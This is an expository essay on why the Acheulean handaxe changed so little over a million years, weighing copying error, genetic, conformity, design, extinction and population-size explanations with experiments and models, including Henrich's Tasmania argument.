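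Handaxes vary far less than they would if copying errors had accumulated unchecked. Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi (2012), in *An Experimental Test of the Accumulated Copying Error Model of Cultural Mutation*, analysed measurements of 2,601 handaxes from 21 sites in Africa, Israel and Britain, between 1.5 million and 300,000 years old. The standard deviation of their length was 30 per cent of the average. Copying errors of 3 per cent would produce that much variation in about 100 generations.

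Kempe and colleagues also measured the errors by asking 200 people, in 20 chains of ten, to resize a picture of a handaxe on a tablet until it matched the previous person's. The errors had a standard deviation of 3.4 per cent, and the chains drifted apart about as fast as the calculation predicts. To keep handaxes as similar as they are over 1.2 million years, the errors would have had to be about 20 times smaller, or about a fifth of a millimetre on a 13-centimetre handaxe.

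In half of the chains, the picture started larger than the one to be matched. People tended to leave it slightly too large, and the average size grew. Someone flaking a handaxe also starts with a stone that is too big, so the same tendency might have made handaxes grow over time. The effect may come from using a tablet, but if it also occurs in flaking, the steady size of handaxes is even more surprising.

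The archaeologists Hosfield, Cole and McNabb (2018), in *Less of a Bird's Song than a Hard Rock Ensemble*, object that resizing a picture is nothing like flaking a stone, which takes planning and an understanding of how stone breaks. They are right, but flaking is probably less accurate than resizing, so the copying errors would be larger. They also point out that nobody can show that handaxe makers formed unbroken populations, especially in Eurasia. This matters less than it seems, because if newcomers replaced a group that had died out, the newcomers' design had been copied for just as many generations, unless somebody had reinvented it along the way.

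### What could have held the size steady

The calculation assumes that each learner copies one person, that the errors are independent, and that nobody corrects them. The first assumption is doubtful. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes the philosopher Kim Sterelny's argument that people usually learn from several others and from the task itself. Learning from several people would slow the drift a great deal but not stop it. If everyone in a group of 25 aimed for the average length of all the group's handaxes, most of the errors would cancel out, and the average would move by only about 0.6 per cent per generation. The spread would be a factor of 1.8 after 10,000 generations and about five over the whole history of the handaxe.

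Even very weak correction stops copying errors from accumulating without limit. Suppose each learner copies one person, with the usual 3 per cent error, but experience of using handaxes pulls the length back towards a convenient one. If this undoes just 1 per cent of the deviation in each generation, the spread in log length stops growing at about 0.21, a factor of 1.24, however many generations pass, because the pull gets stronger as the deviation grows while new errors stay the same size. Real handaxes vary more than that, so an even weaker correction would have been enough.

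The narrow range of handaxe sizes shows that something kept size steady, but not what. Natural selection could have favoured people with an inborn sense of the right size. Toolmakers could also have adjusted size through experience, making the next handaxe smaller if the last was too heavy for butchery. Kempe and colleagues suggest that toolmakers may never have copied size at all, and that each learned from use what felt right, much as people choose shoes that fit.

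### Was the handaxe partly in the genes?

In *The acheulean handaxe*, Corbey, Jagich and colleagues (2016) proposed that genes at least partly controlled the form of the handaxe. They suggested that young hominins inherited a tendency towards certain routines rather than a plan of the finished tool. These routines would include flaking both faces, working from the tip down and keeping the two sides symmetrical. Young hominins would then have refined them by watching others, as young songbirds refine a partly inborn song.

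Corbey and colleagues argue that genes could guide something as complicated as making a handaxe. They point to long-tailed tits, which use inborn routines and their own experience to build a round nest from thousands of pieces of lichen, moss and spider's web. A bird doesn't need a plan of the whole nest, because each stage prompts the next.

They also suggest how such a tendency could have evolved. If every hominin needed to make handaxes, those who picked up the skill more easily would have left more offspring. Over many generations, hominins would have needed less and less teaching to learn it. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

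The evidence that genes influenced handaxes includes the copying-error argument. Corbey and colleagues also cite models and studies of living peoples, which suggest that traditions in small, isolated groups should diverge quickly, yet handaxes are similar from South Africa to Britain. If genes strongly influenced how handaxes were made, the faster change after about 300,000 years ago could mark the point at which hominins began to rely more on learning from one another.

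Corbey and colleagues' most distinctive evidence comes from China. In the 1940s the archaeologist Hallam Movius drew a line across Asia, with handaxes to the west of it and none to the east. Archaeologists have since found handaxes in southern China, about 1,500 kilometres beyond the line. Corbey and colleagues argue that hominins there could hardly have kept in touch with handaxe makers so far away, or have passed on the skill for generations without using it. A genetically inherited tendency to make handaxes could have gone unused until hominins found suitable stone.

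Hosfield and colleagues answer that hominins could travel such distances over the years and take their skills with them. They add that other archaeologists now reject the line. In some parts of Europe, hominins made few or no handaxes, and a lack of suitable stone does not always explain why.

Their main objection is that handaxes vary more than Corbey and colleagues allow, and in ways that look learned. The best example is Boxgrove, where the ancient land surface was exposed for only 75 to 100 years, or four or five generations. Makers there finished an unusually large share of their handaxes with the sharpening blow along the tip, although the butchery seems to have been much like that at other sites. A habit that is common in one place for a few generations is unlikely to be genetic. At Swanscombe, also in southern England, small pointed handaxes dominate the lower gravels and oval ones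 the loam at the top. Such changes may reflect the stone available or the arrival of new people.

Corbey and colleagues can accept some local habits, since they expect learning to add detail to an inherited outline. The dispute is therefore partly about how much of the handaxe is learned detail. They have a stronger case when they say that archaeologists had assumed since the nineteenth century, without ever testing it, that handaxes were cultural. John McNabb, one of their critics, agrees with them on this point.

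If hominins inherited a tendency to make handaxes, one who grew up without seeing a handaxe should still have tended to flake stones on both faces, as hand-raised crows take up sticks without a tutor. Nobody can test this, because the handaxe makers are extinct, and nobody has identified such genes. The steady size of handaxes doesn't favour genes over learning. Like a learned technique, an inherited tendency would drift over tens of thousands of generations unless natural selection removed the less useful variants, so the genetic explanation also depends on some handaxes working better than others.

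### Did toolmakers keep reinventing it?

One explanation is that each generation worked out the handaxe for itself, so copying errors could not accumulate. On this view, the handaxe was a latent solution, like stick use in crows, and it stayed the same because the same hands, stone and tasks kept leading people to it.

The best evidence that people can work out stone flaking alone concerns tools simpler than the handaxe. In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (Snyder, Reeves and Tennie, 2022), 28 people each spent up to four hours alone with a granite block, a river cobble, pieces of glass that would flake like stone, and a box tied shut with a rope and containing a reward. Nobody told them to make a cutting tool or showed them how. Afterwards, 25 of them reported that they had never seen anyone flake stone.

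Twenty-two of those 25 made sharp pieces and used them without prompting. Two had never heard of stone tools, and both made a cutting edge within 24 minutes. One smashed the glass on the floor with the cobble, and the other struck it against the edge of the granite. Between them, the 28 participants discovered all four flaking techniques the researchers were looking for.

This is good evidence that the Oldowan didn't require anyone to copy a technique. It is weaker evidence about how hominins actually learned, since modern adults have used knives all their lives and know that broken glass cuts. It also provides little evidence about handaxes, because nobody in the experiment was trying to make one.

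However, a handaxe-like shape can appear without anyone intending it. In an experiment reported in Moore and Perston (2016), *Experimental Insights into the Cognitive Significance of Early Stone Tools*, an experienced stoneworker chipped down 59 cobbles and large flakes. Before each blow he marked every place he could strike, and a random number generator chose one. He tried to remove as large a flake as possible each time but couldn't plan ahead. Some of the stones still ended up resembling crude handaxes, and others looked as if someone had prepared them to yield a particular flake.

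Some of the similarity between simple handaxes may therefore come from the way stone breaks, but this can't explain the refined ones. In *Further Thoughts on Genetic Arguments for Handaxes*, McNabb (2020) reports that in experiments, novices find it very hard to work out the process from finished handaxes alone and do better if they can watch someone make one. Other experiments suggest that beginners do not discover for themselves how to prepare the edge before a blow, a technique the toolmakers at Boxgrove used. If people who can study a finished handaxe struggle to make one, few are likely to manage it with no example at all.

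The geography of handaxes is also evidence against constant reinvention. The oldest are African, those in India are somewhat later, and those in Europe later still, as one would expect if the makers or their skills spread from Africa. If any group could invent the handaxe, it should have appeared at scattered times wherever people had good stone and large animals to cut up. Handaxes from East Africa and India also seem to differ consistently in their proportions, which suggests that people in each region learned from one another.

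Hominins in East Asia may have developed handaxes separately, starting from the same simple flaking that the first African handaxe makers knew. A few independent inventions would be consistent with the view that hominins learned the skill from others between those inventions. A population might invent the handaxe once in several hundred thousand years even if it was too hard for most individuals to invent in a lifetime.

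### Copying closely, and choosing not to change

Most archaeologists attribute the sameness of handaxes to social learning. Corbey and colleagues quote Ceri Shipton and two co-authors as crediting "a propensity for true imitation", meaning copying how someone works as well as the result. But even accurate copying can't hold size steady for a million years if it is done only by eye, because a careful copyist wouldn't notice an error of 3 per cent, and such errors would build up from one copy to the next.

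Finkel and Barkai (2018), in *The Acheulean Handaxe Technological Persistence*, argue that the handaxe changed little because hominins got much of their food from very large animals and needed handaxes to cut up the carcasses. Because the tool was so important, they suggest, people copied what most others did, and in time this became a social norm. Someone who tried an unfamiliar tool on a dead elephant risked wasting meat that the whole group needed.

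Finkel and Barkai's explanation fits the fact that hominins changed other things during the same period, including how they used fire and bone. If they had been unable to innovate, their other practices should have changed as little as the handaxe did. Archaeologists could also test the explanation by checking whether designs were less standardized where people hunted mainly small animals, and whether people gave up the handaxe more readily where the largest animals became scarce.

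Social norms, however, usually make people within a group alike and leave groups different from one another. The number of kisses in a French greeting, for example, varies by region. A norm could explain why the handaxes from Boxgrove look so similar, but not why they share a basic form with much older ones from Tanzania. For a norm to explain this, groups that never met would have had to settle on the same one and keep it as new hominin species arose. If they did so because the form worked well for butchery, then its usefulness explains most of the similarity.

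Conformity also seems to have varied between sites. McNabb suggests that at some English sites, such as Foxhall Road in Ipswich, young hominins learned from several adults who each worked differently, so the group made handaxes of different shapes. At Boxgrove, people kept much closer to one pattern. Finkel and Barkai's mechanism may have operated in some groups, but there is little sign of a single strict norm throughout the Acheulean.

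### A design that was already good enough

A simpler possibility is that the handaxe worked well enough that nobody had much reason to change it. McNabb compares it to a steel knife. Knives differ in size, decoration and detail, but nearly all have a handle and a blade because people need something to hold and something to cut with. A handaxe needed a long cutting edge and enough width and weight to use by hand. Butchering a deer requires much the same tool in a warm period as in a cold one, so Hosfield and colleagues see no reason to expect handaxes to change with the climate.

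Some direct evidence suggests that handaxe size depended on the hand. In a study that Hosfield and colleagues cite, women preferred handling smaller handaxes, up to 65 millimetres wide, and men larger ones, up to 93 millimetres. Of the 3,556 handaxes in the largest available set of measurements, 88 per cent are between 50 and 110 millimetres wide. This range is broad, and few hand bones survive from the hominins who made handaxes, but it would be surprising if so many fitted a modern hand by chance.

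The method of manufacture also limited the possible shapes. Someone who wants a cutting edge all the way round and thins the stone from both faces with a soft hammer will usually produce an oval or heart-shaped tool. Few other shapes would work as a hand-held knife. If so, copying errors should have varied handaxes only within a limited range of shapes.

McNabb looked for this pattern at sites where archaeologists can tell older handaxes from younger ones. Near Casablanca in Morocco, handaxes from three successive localities generally became thinner, wider and less pointed. At the Cave of Hearths in South Africa, he found no significant difference between three layers, though the samples were small. Two other sites showed modest differences. Most shapes occurred throughout each sequence, and the changes were mainly among the less common ones. One would expect this if use and manufacture limited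 a handaxe's shape and local habits varied within those limits.

This explanation best accounts for the steady size, since people who used handaxes every week would notice one that was much too big or too small. It also fits the way skill levelled off after about a million years ago. If a thinner, more regular handaxe cut no better, toolmakers gained nothing by working harder on it.

The handaxe's usefulness explains why it kept its form for so long, but not why nobody replaced it sooner. A tool can be good enough without being the best available. Steel knives kept the basic shape of bronze ones, but steel still replaced bronze. Later toolmakers still butchered carcasses but came to prefer flakes from prepared cores, some of which they fixed to handles. If these flakes were better for butchery, they would also have been better 500,000 years earlier.

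The fact that a tool lasted also doesn't show that it was "good enough". An experiment could disprove that claim for the handaxe by finding a small change, within the toolmakers' abilities, that made it cut much faster. Lack of need would then not explain why they didn't adopt the change.

### Improvements that died with their inventors

Perhaps hominins did find better designs, but the few people who knew them died before others learned them. Archaeologists would almost certainly never find a trace of such designs.

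Premo and Kuhn (2010), in *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity*, tested a version of this idea in a computer simulation of 100 groups of 25 individuals on a ten-by-ten grid. In each generation, every group had a fixed chance of dying out. When one did, half of a neighbouring group moved into the empty place. Each young individual copied a randomly chosen adult from its own group, with occasional errors that moved a trait one step up or down. Premo and Kuhn did not distinguish errors from innovations and assumed that neither affected survival.

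When about one group in ten died out per generation, the population kept fewer variants, the groups resembled one another more, and less change built up over 100,000 generations. On several measures, the outcome was much like that of a population without extinctions where everyone copied the most common variant. So the sameness that archaeologists attribute to strict conformity or a lack of inventiveness could instead come from groups repeatedly dying out.

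At that rate an average group would last only ten generations, or about 200 years. Nobody knows how often handaxe-making groups died out. Premo and Kuhn point out that Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups and ate a lot of meat, and that meat-eating species are more prone to extinction. They also think people disappeared from northern Europe in cold periods because local groups died out, not because they all moved south. The breaks Key found in the northern European handaxe record fit this explanation. But much of the evidence concerns Europe and Neanderthals, who came late in the history of the handaxe.

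Local extinctions are also a poor explanation for the steady size of handaxes. They reduce the number of lines of copying, but the surviving lines still go through just as many generations. If all the groups in a region descended from one that lived a few centuries earlier, their handaxes would look alike, but over 10,000 generations their shared design would drift as far as any other.

Useful improvements might also survive better than the neutral traits in Premo and Kuhn's simulation, because learners would choose them and groups that had them might live longer. The simulated groups also did not learn from each other. Premo and Kuhn acknowledge that with enough contact between groups, extinctions might even increase diversity and speed up change.

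Sterelny (2020), in *Innovation, life history and social networks in human evolution*, tries to explain the slow pace of early technology by how hominins grew up and whom they knew. *Life history* is the timetable of a species' life, including how long the young depend on adults and how long adults live. It affects how much time an individual has to learn a skill and who is around to teach it. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that young chimpanzees learn their most important foraging skills almost entirely from their mothers, while human children also learn from their fathers and many other people.

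If early handaxe makers were closer to the chimpanzee pattern, an invention would have had few ways to spread. Suppose a woman finds a better way to thin the tip of a handaxe. Her children may learn it, but if hardly anyone else watches her work and her group seldom meets another on friendly terms, the method will last only if her family passes it down for generations. Even if someone makes such a discovery every century, archaeologists may find nothing new for 100,000 years.

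According to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, large and fluid social networks brought in more ideas and people, which would explain why technology changed faster in the African Middle and Late Stone Ages. If so, signs of wider contact should appear before or along with the faster change. One possible sign is how far people carried stone from its source, which Premo and Kuhn propose as a rough measure of how connected groups were.

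It is hard to test whether small networks slowed change, because there is almost no direct evidence about the social lives of early handaxe makers. McNabb infers from large butchered animals and shared fires that they cooperated within groups. At Southfleet Road in England, the excavator estimated that between four and 13 hominins cut up an elephant. So a young hominin may have had several people to watch, but we can't tell from this how often groups met. Using chimpanzees as a stand-in is risky, and inferring small networks from slow change would be circular. The handaxe also reached India and western Europe, so designs and the people who knew them did travel, though perhaps very slowly. Like local extinctions, small networks can explain why improvements disappeared but not why handaxes stayed the same size.

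### How well each explanation fits

The explanations are compatible, and a combination fits the evidence better than any one of them. Handaxe makers probably learned from one another, since refined handaxes are hard to reinvent and local habits came and went. Everyday use would have kept size and shape within limits, even without genetic influence. Lost inventions could explain why nothing replaced the handaxe, though the evidence for them is mostly indirect. An inherited tendency to flake stone in a certain way remains possible.

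| Explanation | Facts it fits | Facts it does not fit or leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Partly genetic control | The same basic form on three continents; faster change later, if hominins came to rely more on learning | Habits limited to one site or period; areas with suitable stone but few or no handaxes |
| Repeated reinvention | Simple handaxes in distant places; no build-up of copying errors | Refined handaxes, which are hard to make without a teacher; the apparent spread from Africa |
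| Close copying and conservatism | Uniform handaxes at Boxgrove; change in other tools at the same time | The same basic form in groups that never met; steady size, unless use corrected the errors |
| A design good enough for its job | Steady size; widths that suit the hand; the same form in different climates | Why nobody found a better tool sooner |
| Local extinctions | Few lasting novelties; breaks in the northern European record | Steady size over very long periods |
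| Life history and small networks | Few lasting novelties; faster change later, if contacts widened | Steady size; the spread of the handaxe itself over long distances |

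## What has to be true for improvements to pile up?

Hominins may have invented better tools than the handaxe and then forgotten them. Whether improvements pile up depends on how quickly a population invents and loses them, and a small change in either rate can turn a stalled technology into one that keeps growing.

### A threshold between stalling and growing

The model below is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Let *n* be the number of improvements a population currently has. In each generation, people make *a* new ones from scratch. Each existing improvement also leads to *b* more, as a forked apple pole might give somebody the idea of hanging a bag below the fork. People also lose a share *d* of their improvements, because the few who knew them died or nobody learned them properly. Over one generation, *n* therefore changes by

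*a* + (*b* − *d*) × *n*

Suppose *a* is 0.1, so people make one improvement from scratch every ten generations, and *d* is 0.05, so they lose one in twenty each generation. If improvements never lead to others (*b* = 0), *n* levels off at 2, where losses equal gains. If *b* is 0.04, improvements lead to new ones almost as fast as people lose them, and *n* levels off at 10. If *b* is 0.06, improvements lead to new ones faster than people lose them, and *n* grows without limit. The table shows *n* for a population that starts with no improvements.

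| *b* | *d* | After 20 generations | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.06 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 17.0 | about 210,000 |
| 0.04 | 0.03 | 2.2 | 17.0 | about 210,000 |

The last two rows are identical because only the difference between *b* and *d* matters. A population stuck at 10 can get past that level by building more on what it already has, which raises *b*, or by losing less of it, which lowers *d*. Either greater inventiveness or better copying can therefore be enough to cross the threshold, and the model alone can't show which of them early hominins lacked.

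Inventing more from scratch doesn't have the same effect. Doubling *a* raises the ceiling from 10 to 20 but doesn't remove it. Chimpanzees may face such a ceiling, since those that Vale and colleagues tested invented far more than they copied.

The threshold would also be hard to spot in the archaeological record. After 20 generations, or about 400 years, the population just above it has 2.2 improvements and the one just below it has 1.8.

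The model leaves out a great deal. Nobody could keep 210,000 improvements going by memory alone, so *d* would rise as people had more to learn. If people lose one improvement in twenty each generation, an improvement lasts about 400 years on average, so the population would keep replacing old improvements with new ones even after the total stopped growing. The basic handaxe lasted thousands of times longer, presumably because so many people made and used it. The model therefore fits refinements to the handaxe better than the handaxe itself.

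### Does it come down to copying?

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, compared the effects of inventing and forgetting in a simulation. A group starts with two of the ten simple traits it could discover from scratch. At each step, it discovers another of the ten, combines two traits, modifies one, or loses one. It tends to lose less useful traits first. Lewis and Laland ran the simulation for 5,000 steps with many settings of the probabilities of these four events, then scored each group on the number, complexity and usefulness of its traits.

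On its own, the probability of loss accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in the score. Combination accounted for 30 per cent and modification for 10 per cent, while discovery from scratch made no detectable difference. Traits accumulated only when losses made up no more than half of events, and accumulated much more when that share fell to 40 per cent.

The threshold of one half is partly a result of arithmetic. The four probabilities have to add up to one, so when more than half of the events are losses, the group loses traits more often than it gains them. Lewis and Laland addressed this with a second set of simulations in which the rates varied independently, and loss still mattered most. But modification had a larger effect than combination in those simulations, which weakens their conclusion that progress depends mainly on combining traits.

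A lower loss rate also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate copying. The simulation doesn't model copying. Lewis and Laland used the loss rate as a stand-in for copying fidelity because an earlier model had shown that traits last far longer when learners copy accurately. They acknowledge that a population can also lose fewer traits because it is larger, and that nobody has measured how accurately different species pass on their skills.

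Forgetting can even help improvements pile up. Vinicius, Rizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour*, simulated 300 people in 15 groups who paired up and tried to combine their tools into better ones. When people remembered every tool but did not share new ones, the best tools reached stage 3 after 150 rounds. When they shared new tools with family and neighbours, the best tools reached stage 8. When each person could remember only eight tools and forgot the worst to make room for each new one, the best tools reached stage 5 without sharing and up to stage 12 with it. People who had forgotten their poorer tools probably combined their best ones more often.

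Keeping a skill does not always require exact imitation. Truskanov and Prat, in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, argue that copying with some trial and error may be sturdier than precise copying, which is vulnerable when conditions vary. A toolmaker whose stone differs from her teacher's has to adjust her blows to get the same result. Their argument fits the idea that everyday use kept handaxes within a limited range of sizes.

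Few species copy accurately, which is puzzling if keeping improvements is so valuable. Accurate copying may be beneficial only in unusual conditions. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) reports that it evolves when learning alone is infrequent and carries a fitness penalty, and more robustly when traits are simple and problems easy. Accurate copying is therefore unlikely to start with complicated tools.

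Another possibility is that social learning benefits a species only if it is accurate enough. In simulations reported in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions if social learning was already common and more than 85 per cent accurate. If the animals mostly learned alone at the start, accuracy had to be close to 100 per cent. These figures may be too high, because the researchers deliberately made social learning harder to evolve in the simulations.

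### Long plateaus and sudden bursts

A population can also move from one ceiling to a higher one without any change in its members' brains. *Game-Changing Innovations* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2016) describes a simulation in which people occasionally make a "lucky leap", a major invention that opens the way to several related tools. Each person has the same small chance of making one, so a larger population makes more. It also loses tools more slowly, because more people know them.

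In terms of the simple model, *a* is proportional to the number of people *N*, *d* is proportional to 1/*N*, and *b* is zero. The ceiling *a*/*d* is therefore proportional to *N*², so a population that grows by 40 per cent can keep almost twice as many major inventions.

Kolodny and colleagues then allowed a few lucky leaps to change the rates. Some increased the food supply, and the population grew by 20 to 60 per cent. Others, such as writing, cut the rate of loss by 10 to 50 per cent. The number of tools stayed near its ceiling until one of these rare inventions came along, then climbed quickly to a new ceiling. Two runs with identical settings could look quite different because the timing of these inventions was down to chance. The number of tools rose in steps when the inventions were far apart and fairly smoothly when they came close together.

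A burst of new technology is therefore weak evidence that people had become more intelligent. But the simulation doesn't show that this is how the handaxe's long plateau came about. Nobody knows how often such inventions occurred, and a low enough rate would produce a plateau of any length. Kolodny and colleagues also warn that a patchy record can make gradual change look sudden, and expect that environmental and genetic changes played a part.

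Some evidence of this kind of feedback comes from the last 14,000 years. In *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024) roughly estimated population in eight parts of the world from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period. They found that growth sped up as populations got larger during major expansions. The dates can't show whether technology was the cause.

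### How many learners does a skill need?

The best-known argument about population size concerns how well people make something, rather than how many things they know. Suppose all the apprentice bakers in a region try to copy the croissants of its best baker. Most will make worse ones, but a few may do better through a lucky mistake or an experiment that works. If there are only five apprentices, there may be nobody as good as the master, but if there are 5,000, there will probably be somebody. The next generation can then learn from that person, even if nobody understands why the better croissants are better.

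Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned this idea into a formula. Each of *N* learners copies the most skilled person, whose skill is *S*. The most common result is a skill of *S* − *A*, where *A* is the typical shortfall, and *B* measures how widely the results spread around that value. Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high-skill side.

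The highest of *N* values drawn from this distribution is, on average, *B* × (ln *N* + 0.577) above the most common value. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The best learner in the new generation therefore has an average skill of

*S* − *A* + *B* × (ln *N* + 0.577)

This is higher than *S* if *B* × (ln *N* + 0.577) is greater than *A*. Rearranging gives the critical number of learners:

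*N* > exp(*A*/*B* − 0.577)

The skill needs about 230 learners if *A* is six times *B*, and about 1,670 if *A* is eight times *B*. With fewer learners, the skill gets worse from one generation to the next, even though everyone copies the best person available.

Because *N* enters only through its logarithm, a modest improvement in copying can make up for a large shortage of people. Reducing the ratio from eight to six cuts the number of learners needed by a factor of more than seven. The formula also implies that varied mistakes are useful, because some turn out to be improvements. If better teaching reduced the typical shortfall and the spread in the same proportion, the critical number wouldn't change.

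*The origins of human cumulative culture* notes that a male chimpanzee may see around 20 adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer may see over 300. Under Henrich's formula, learners with 20 potential models can sustain only skills whose ratio of *A* to *B* is below about 3.6. With 300, the limit is about 6.3. This is a rough use of the formula, but it suggests how much seeing more tool users could matter.

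Henrich kept *A* and *B* fixed, so in his model a skill either improves or declines for ever. Real skills presumably become harder to copy as they become more refined, so a skill should settle at the most difficult level that the population can maintain. Handaxe making levelled off about a million years ago, which could mean that populations had reached this limit or, equally, that finer handaxes cut no better.

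### Tasmania after the sea rose

Henrich developed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. People across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, nets and barbed spears.

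Tasmanians seem to have given up some tools that their ancestors made. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 3,000 years later. Bone tools then disappeared. Henrich thinks people used some of them to make warm clothing, which would explain why Tasmanians later wore only wallaby skins over their shoulders. Fish bones also disappeared by about 3,800 years ago, although another researcher suggests the bones came from the stomachs of seals. Meanwhile, Tasmanians gradually improved their stone tools.

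The model can explain why some skills improved while others declined. Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact and left out children, older people and the sex that did not practise a given skill. That left about 800 learners, enough to improve a skill with a ratio of six but too few to maintain one with a ratio of eight. If 4,000 learners had been in contact before the sea rose, they could have improved both.

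Another possibility is that Tasmanians did not need the missing tools. Henrich argues against this by comparing them with the hunter-gatherers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place and ate similar food. The Fuegians used bows, fishing nets, bird snares and several kinds of barbed spear, and one of their arrows took 14 steps and seven tools to make. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger groups to the north.

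This comparison makes climate an unlikely explanation for the simple Tasmanian toolkit. It is weaker evidence for the population model, because the two peoples differed in many other ways, including which neighbours they could borrow ideas from. The model also depends on how hard each skill was to copy, and Henrich did not measure *A* or *B* for any Tasmanian tool.

### Do larger populations have more complex tools?

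Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and its application to Tasmania. They noted that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which look harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, whereas Henrich describes crude canoe-rafts that women sometimes pulled along while swimming.

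They also objected to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In simulations by Krist Vaesen, population size made no difference to skill if learners did whatever most people did, and mattered only within a certain range if they copied someone at random. In further simulations for the 2016 paper, population size had no effect if learners copied only a parent.

The effect of population size in such models also depends on the definition of complexity. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found a much smaller effect when they used the economist Herbert Simon's definition, which concerns how much the parts of something depend on one another.

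Later in 2016, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that copying the best person was a cautious assumption, because learners who are worse at finding good teachers should lose skills more easily. Henrich had calculated in 2004 that if people copy the best person some of the time and a parent the rest of the time, skill changes more slowly but the critical number stays the same. He generously assumed that children lose no skill, on average, when they copy a parent.

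There is evidence that people in small societies do learn from experts. Aka foragers in Central Africa report learning most skills from a parent, but young Aka men learn hunting from great elephant hunters, and the crossbow reached the Aka too recently to have been passed down by parents alone.

Henrich and colleagues have the better case about how people learn today, but it is less clear that the model applies to early hominins. If young hominins learned mainly from their mothers, as chimpanzees do, a larger population would have done little to improve their skills. The reply left the main objection about Tasmania for a separate paper.

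Real toolkits provide a more direct test. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd had found a similar pattern among ten societies in Oceania. Vaesen and colleagues looked at eight studies that also considered other causes and counted only these two as support for an effect of population size. Four of the other six linked complex tools only to the risk of running short of food.

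Henrich and colleagues disputed the count, saying that three of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data and another tested nothing. By their count, two studies were in favour and three against. They also objected that the negative studies relied on census figures, when what matters is how many people learn from one another. A band of 50 that often visits its neighbours may belong to a much larger pool of learners.

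This is a reasonable objection, since the model concerns contact, not population size. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because any negative result could reflect unmeasured contacts. Researchers would have to measure those contacts and check whether they predict toolkits better than risk does.

The results for hunter-gatherers are the most relevant to early hominins, and they mostly do not support an effect of population size. *Expanding the causal menu* notes that in several surveys, risk predicted hunter-gatherer toolkits better than population density did. It quotes Collard and colleagues as saying that more than two-thirds of the tests of population size had failed to support such an effect. Mark Collard also led the study of farmers and herders that did support it, so he was not simply finding what he expected.

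There is a similar disagreement about later prehistory. In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas used a modified version of Henrich's model to argue that complex technology appeared at different times in different regions because their populations became dense enough at different times. Vaesen and colleagues replied that newer genetic estimates suggest that populations in Africa were shrinking when complex technology appeared there, between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago. The older and newer estimates conflict, and both are uncertain, so neither side can rely on them heavily.

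### What experiments show about groups and teaching

In experiments with living people, researchers don't have to guess who had contact with whom. Derex and three colleagues published one in 2013 in which groups watched demonstrations of how to make two tools. The simple tool earned a small reward, and the complex tool earned a larger one but was easier to get wrong. Participants could see how well the others in their group were doing and choose whom to learn from.

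According to Henrich and colleagues, small groups were much more likely than large ones to fall back on the simple tool and lose the ability to make the complex one. People did not always copy the best performer, so the effect of group size does not depend on the extreme assumption that they do.

Other teams have found that larger groups do better at tasks such as tying knots. A 2010 experiment by Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found no such effect. Henrich and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy. This fits the formula, in which an easy skill needs very few learners, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result.

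The experiments show that having too few learners can make a group lose a skill quickly. They can't show how often this happened outside the laboratory, where people have years to practise and can ask a neighbour for help. Skills can also depend on a single part in ways that don't appear in a short task. As Henrich and colleagues point out, people who forget how to make bowstrings lose the use of their bows, and their knowledge of arrows becomes useless too.

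In 2015, Thomas Morgan and colleagues tested copying rather than group size by having people pass simple stone flaking along transmission chains with different kinds of help. *The neural underpinnings of repeated skill transfer in human cultural evolution* (Øhrn, Sjursen and colleagues, 2025) reports that chains with some form of teaching learned the skill better than those in which people had to work it out from the finished product. Chains in which the teacher could speak did especially well.

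Teaching is therefore one way to reduce the shortfall in Henrich's formula, and it may have helped hominins pass on flaking, but the experiment doesn't show that they taught each other. Snyder and colleagues found that modern adults can discover basic flaking alone within a few hours, so faster learning with a teacher doesn't mean that the skill requires one.

Øhrn and colleagues ran a similar experiment with knots. Each participant learned five knots from videos while in a brain scanner, then recorded a demonstration for the next person. The researchers analysed two chains of eight people. The techniques changed as they passed down the chains, and later learners showed more activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and working memory. The researchers suggest that later learners may have had to work harder because information had been lost, though two chains are too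 few to establish this.

Improvements can sometimes accumulate without teaching. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes experiments in which people improved a product from one participant to the next after seeing only finished examples. It also reports that teaching seems to help most with relatively advanced skills. Hominins could therefore have accumulated some simple improvements before they taught as people do now, and those improvements could have made teaching more useful.

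## Would cleverer individuals have been enough?

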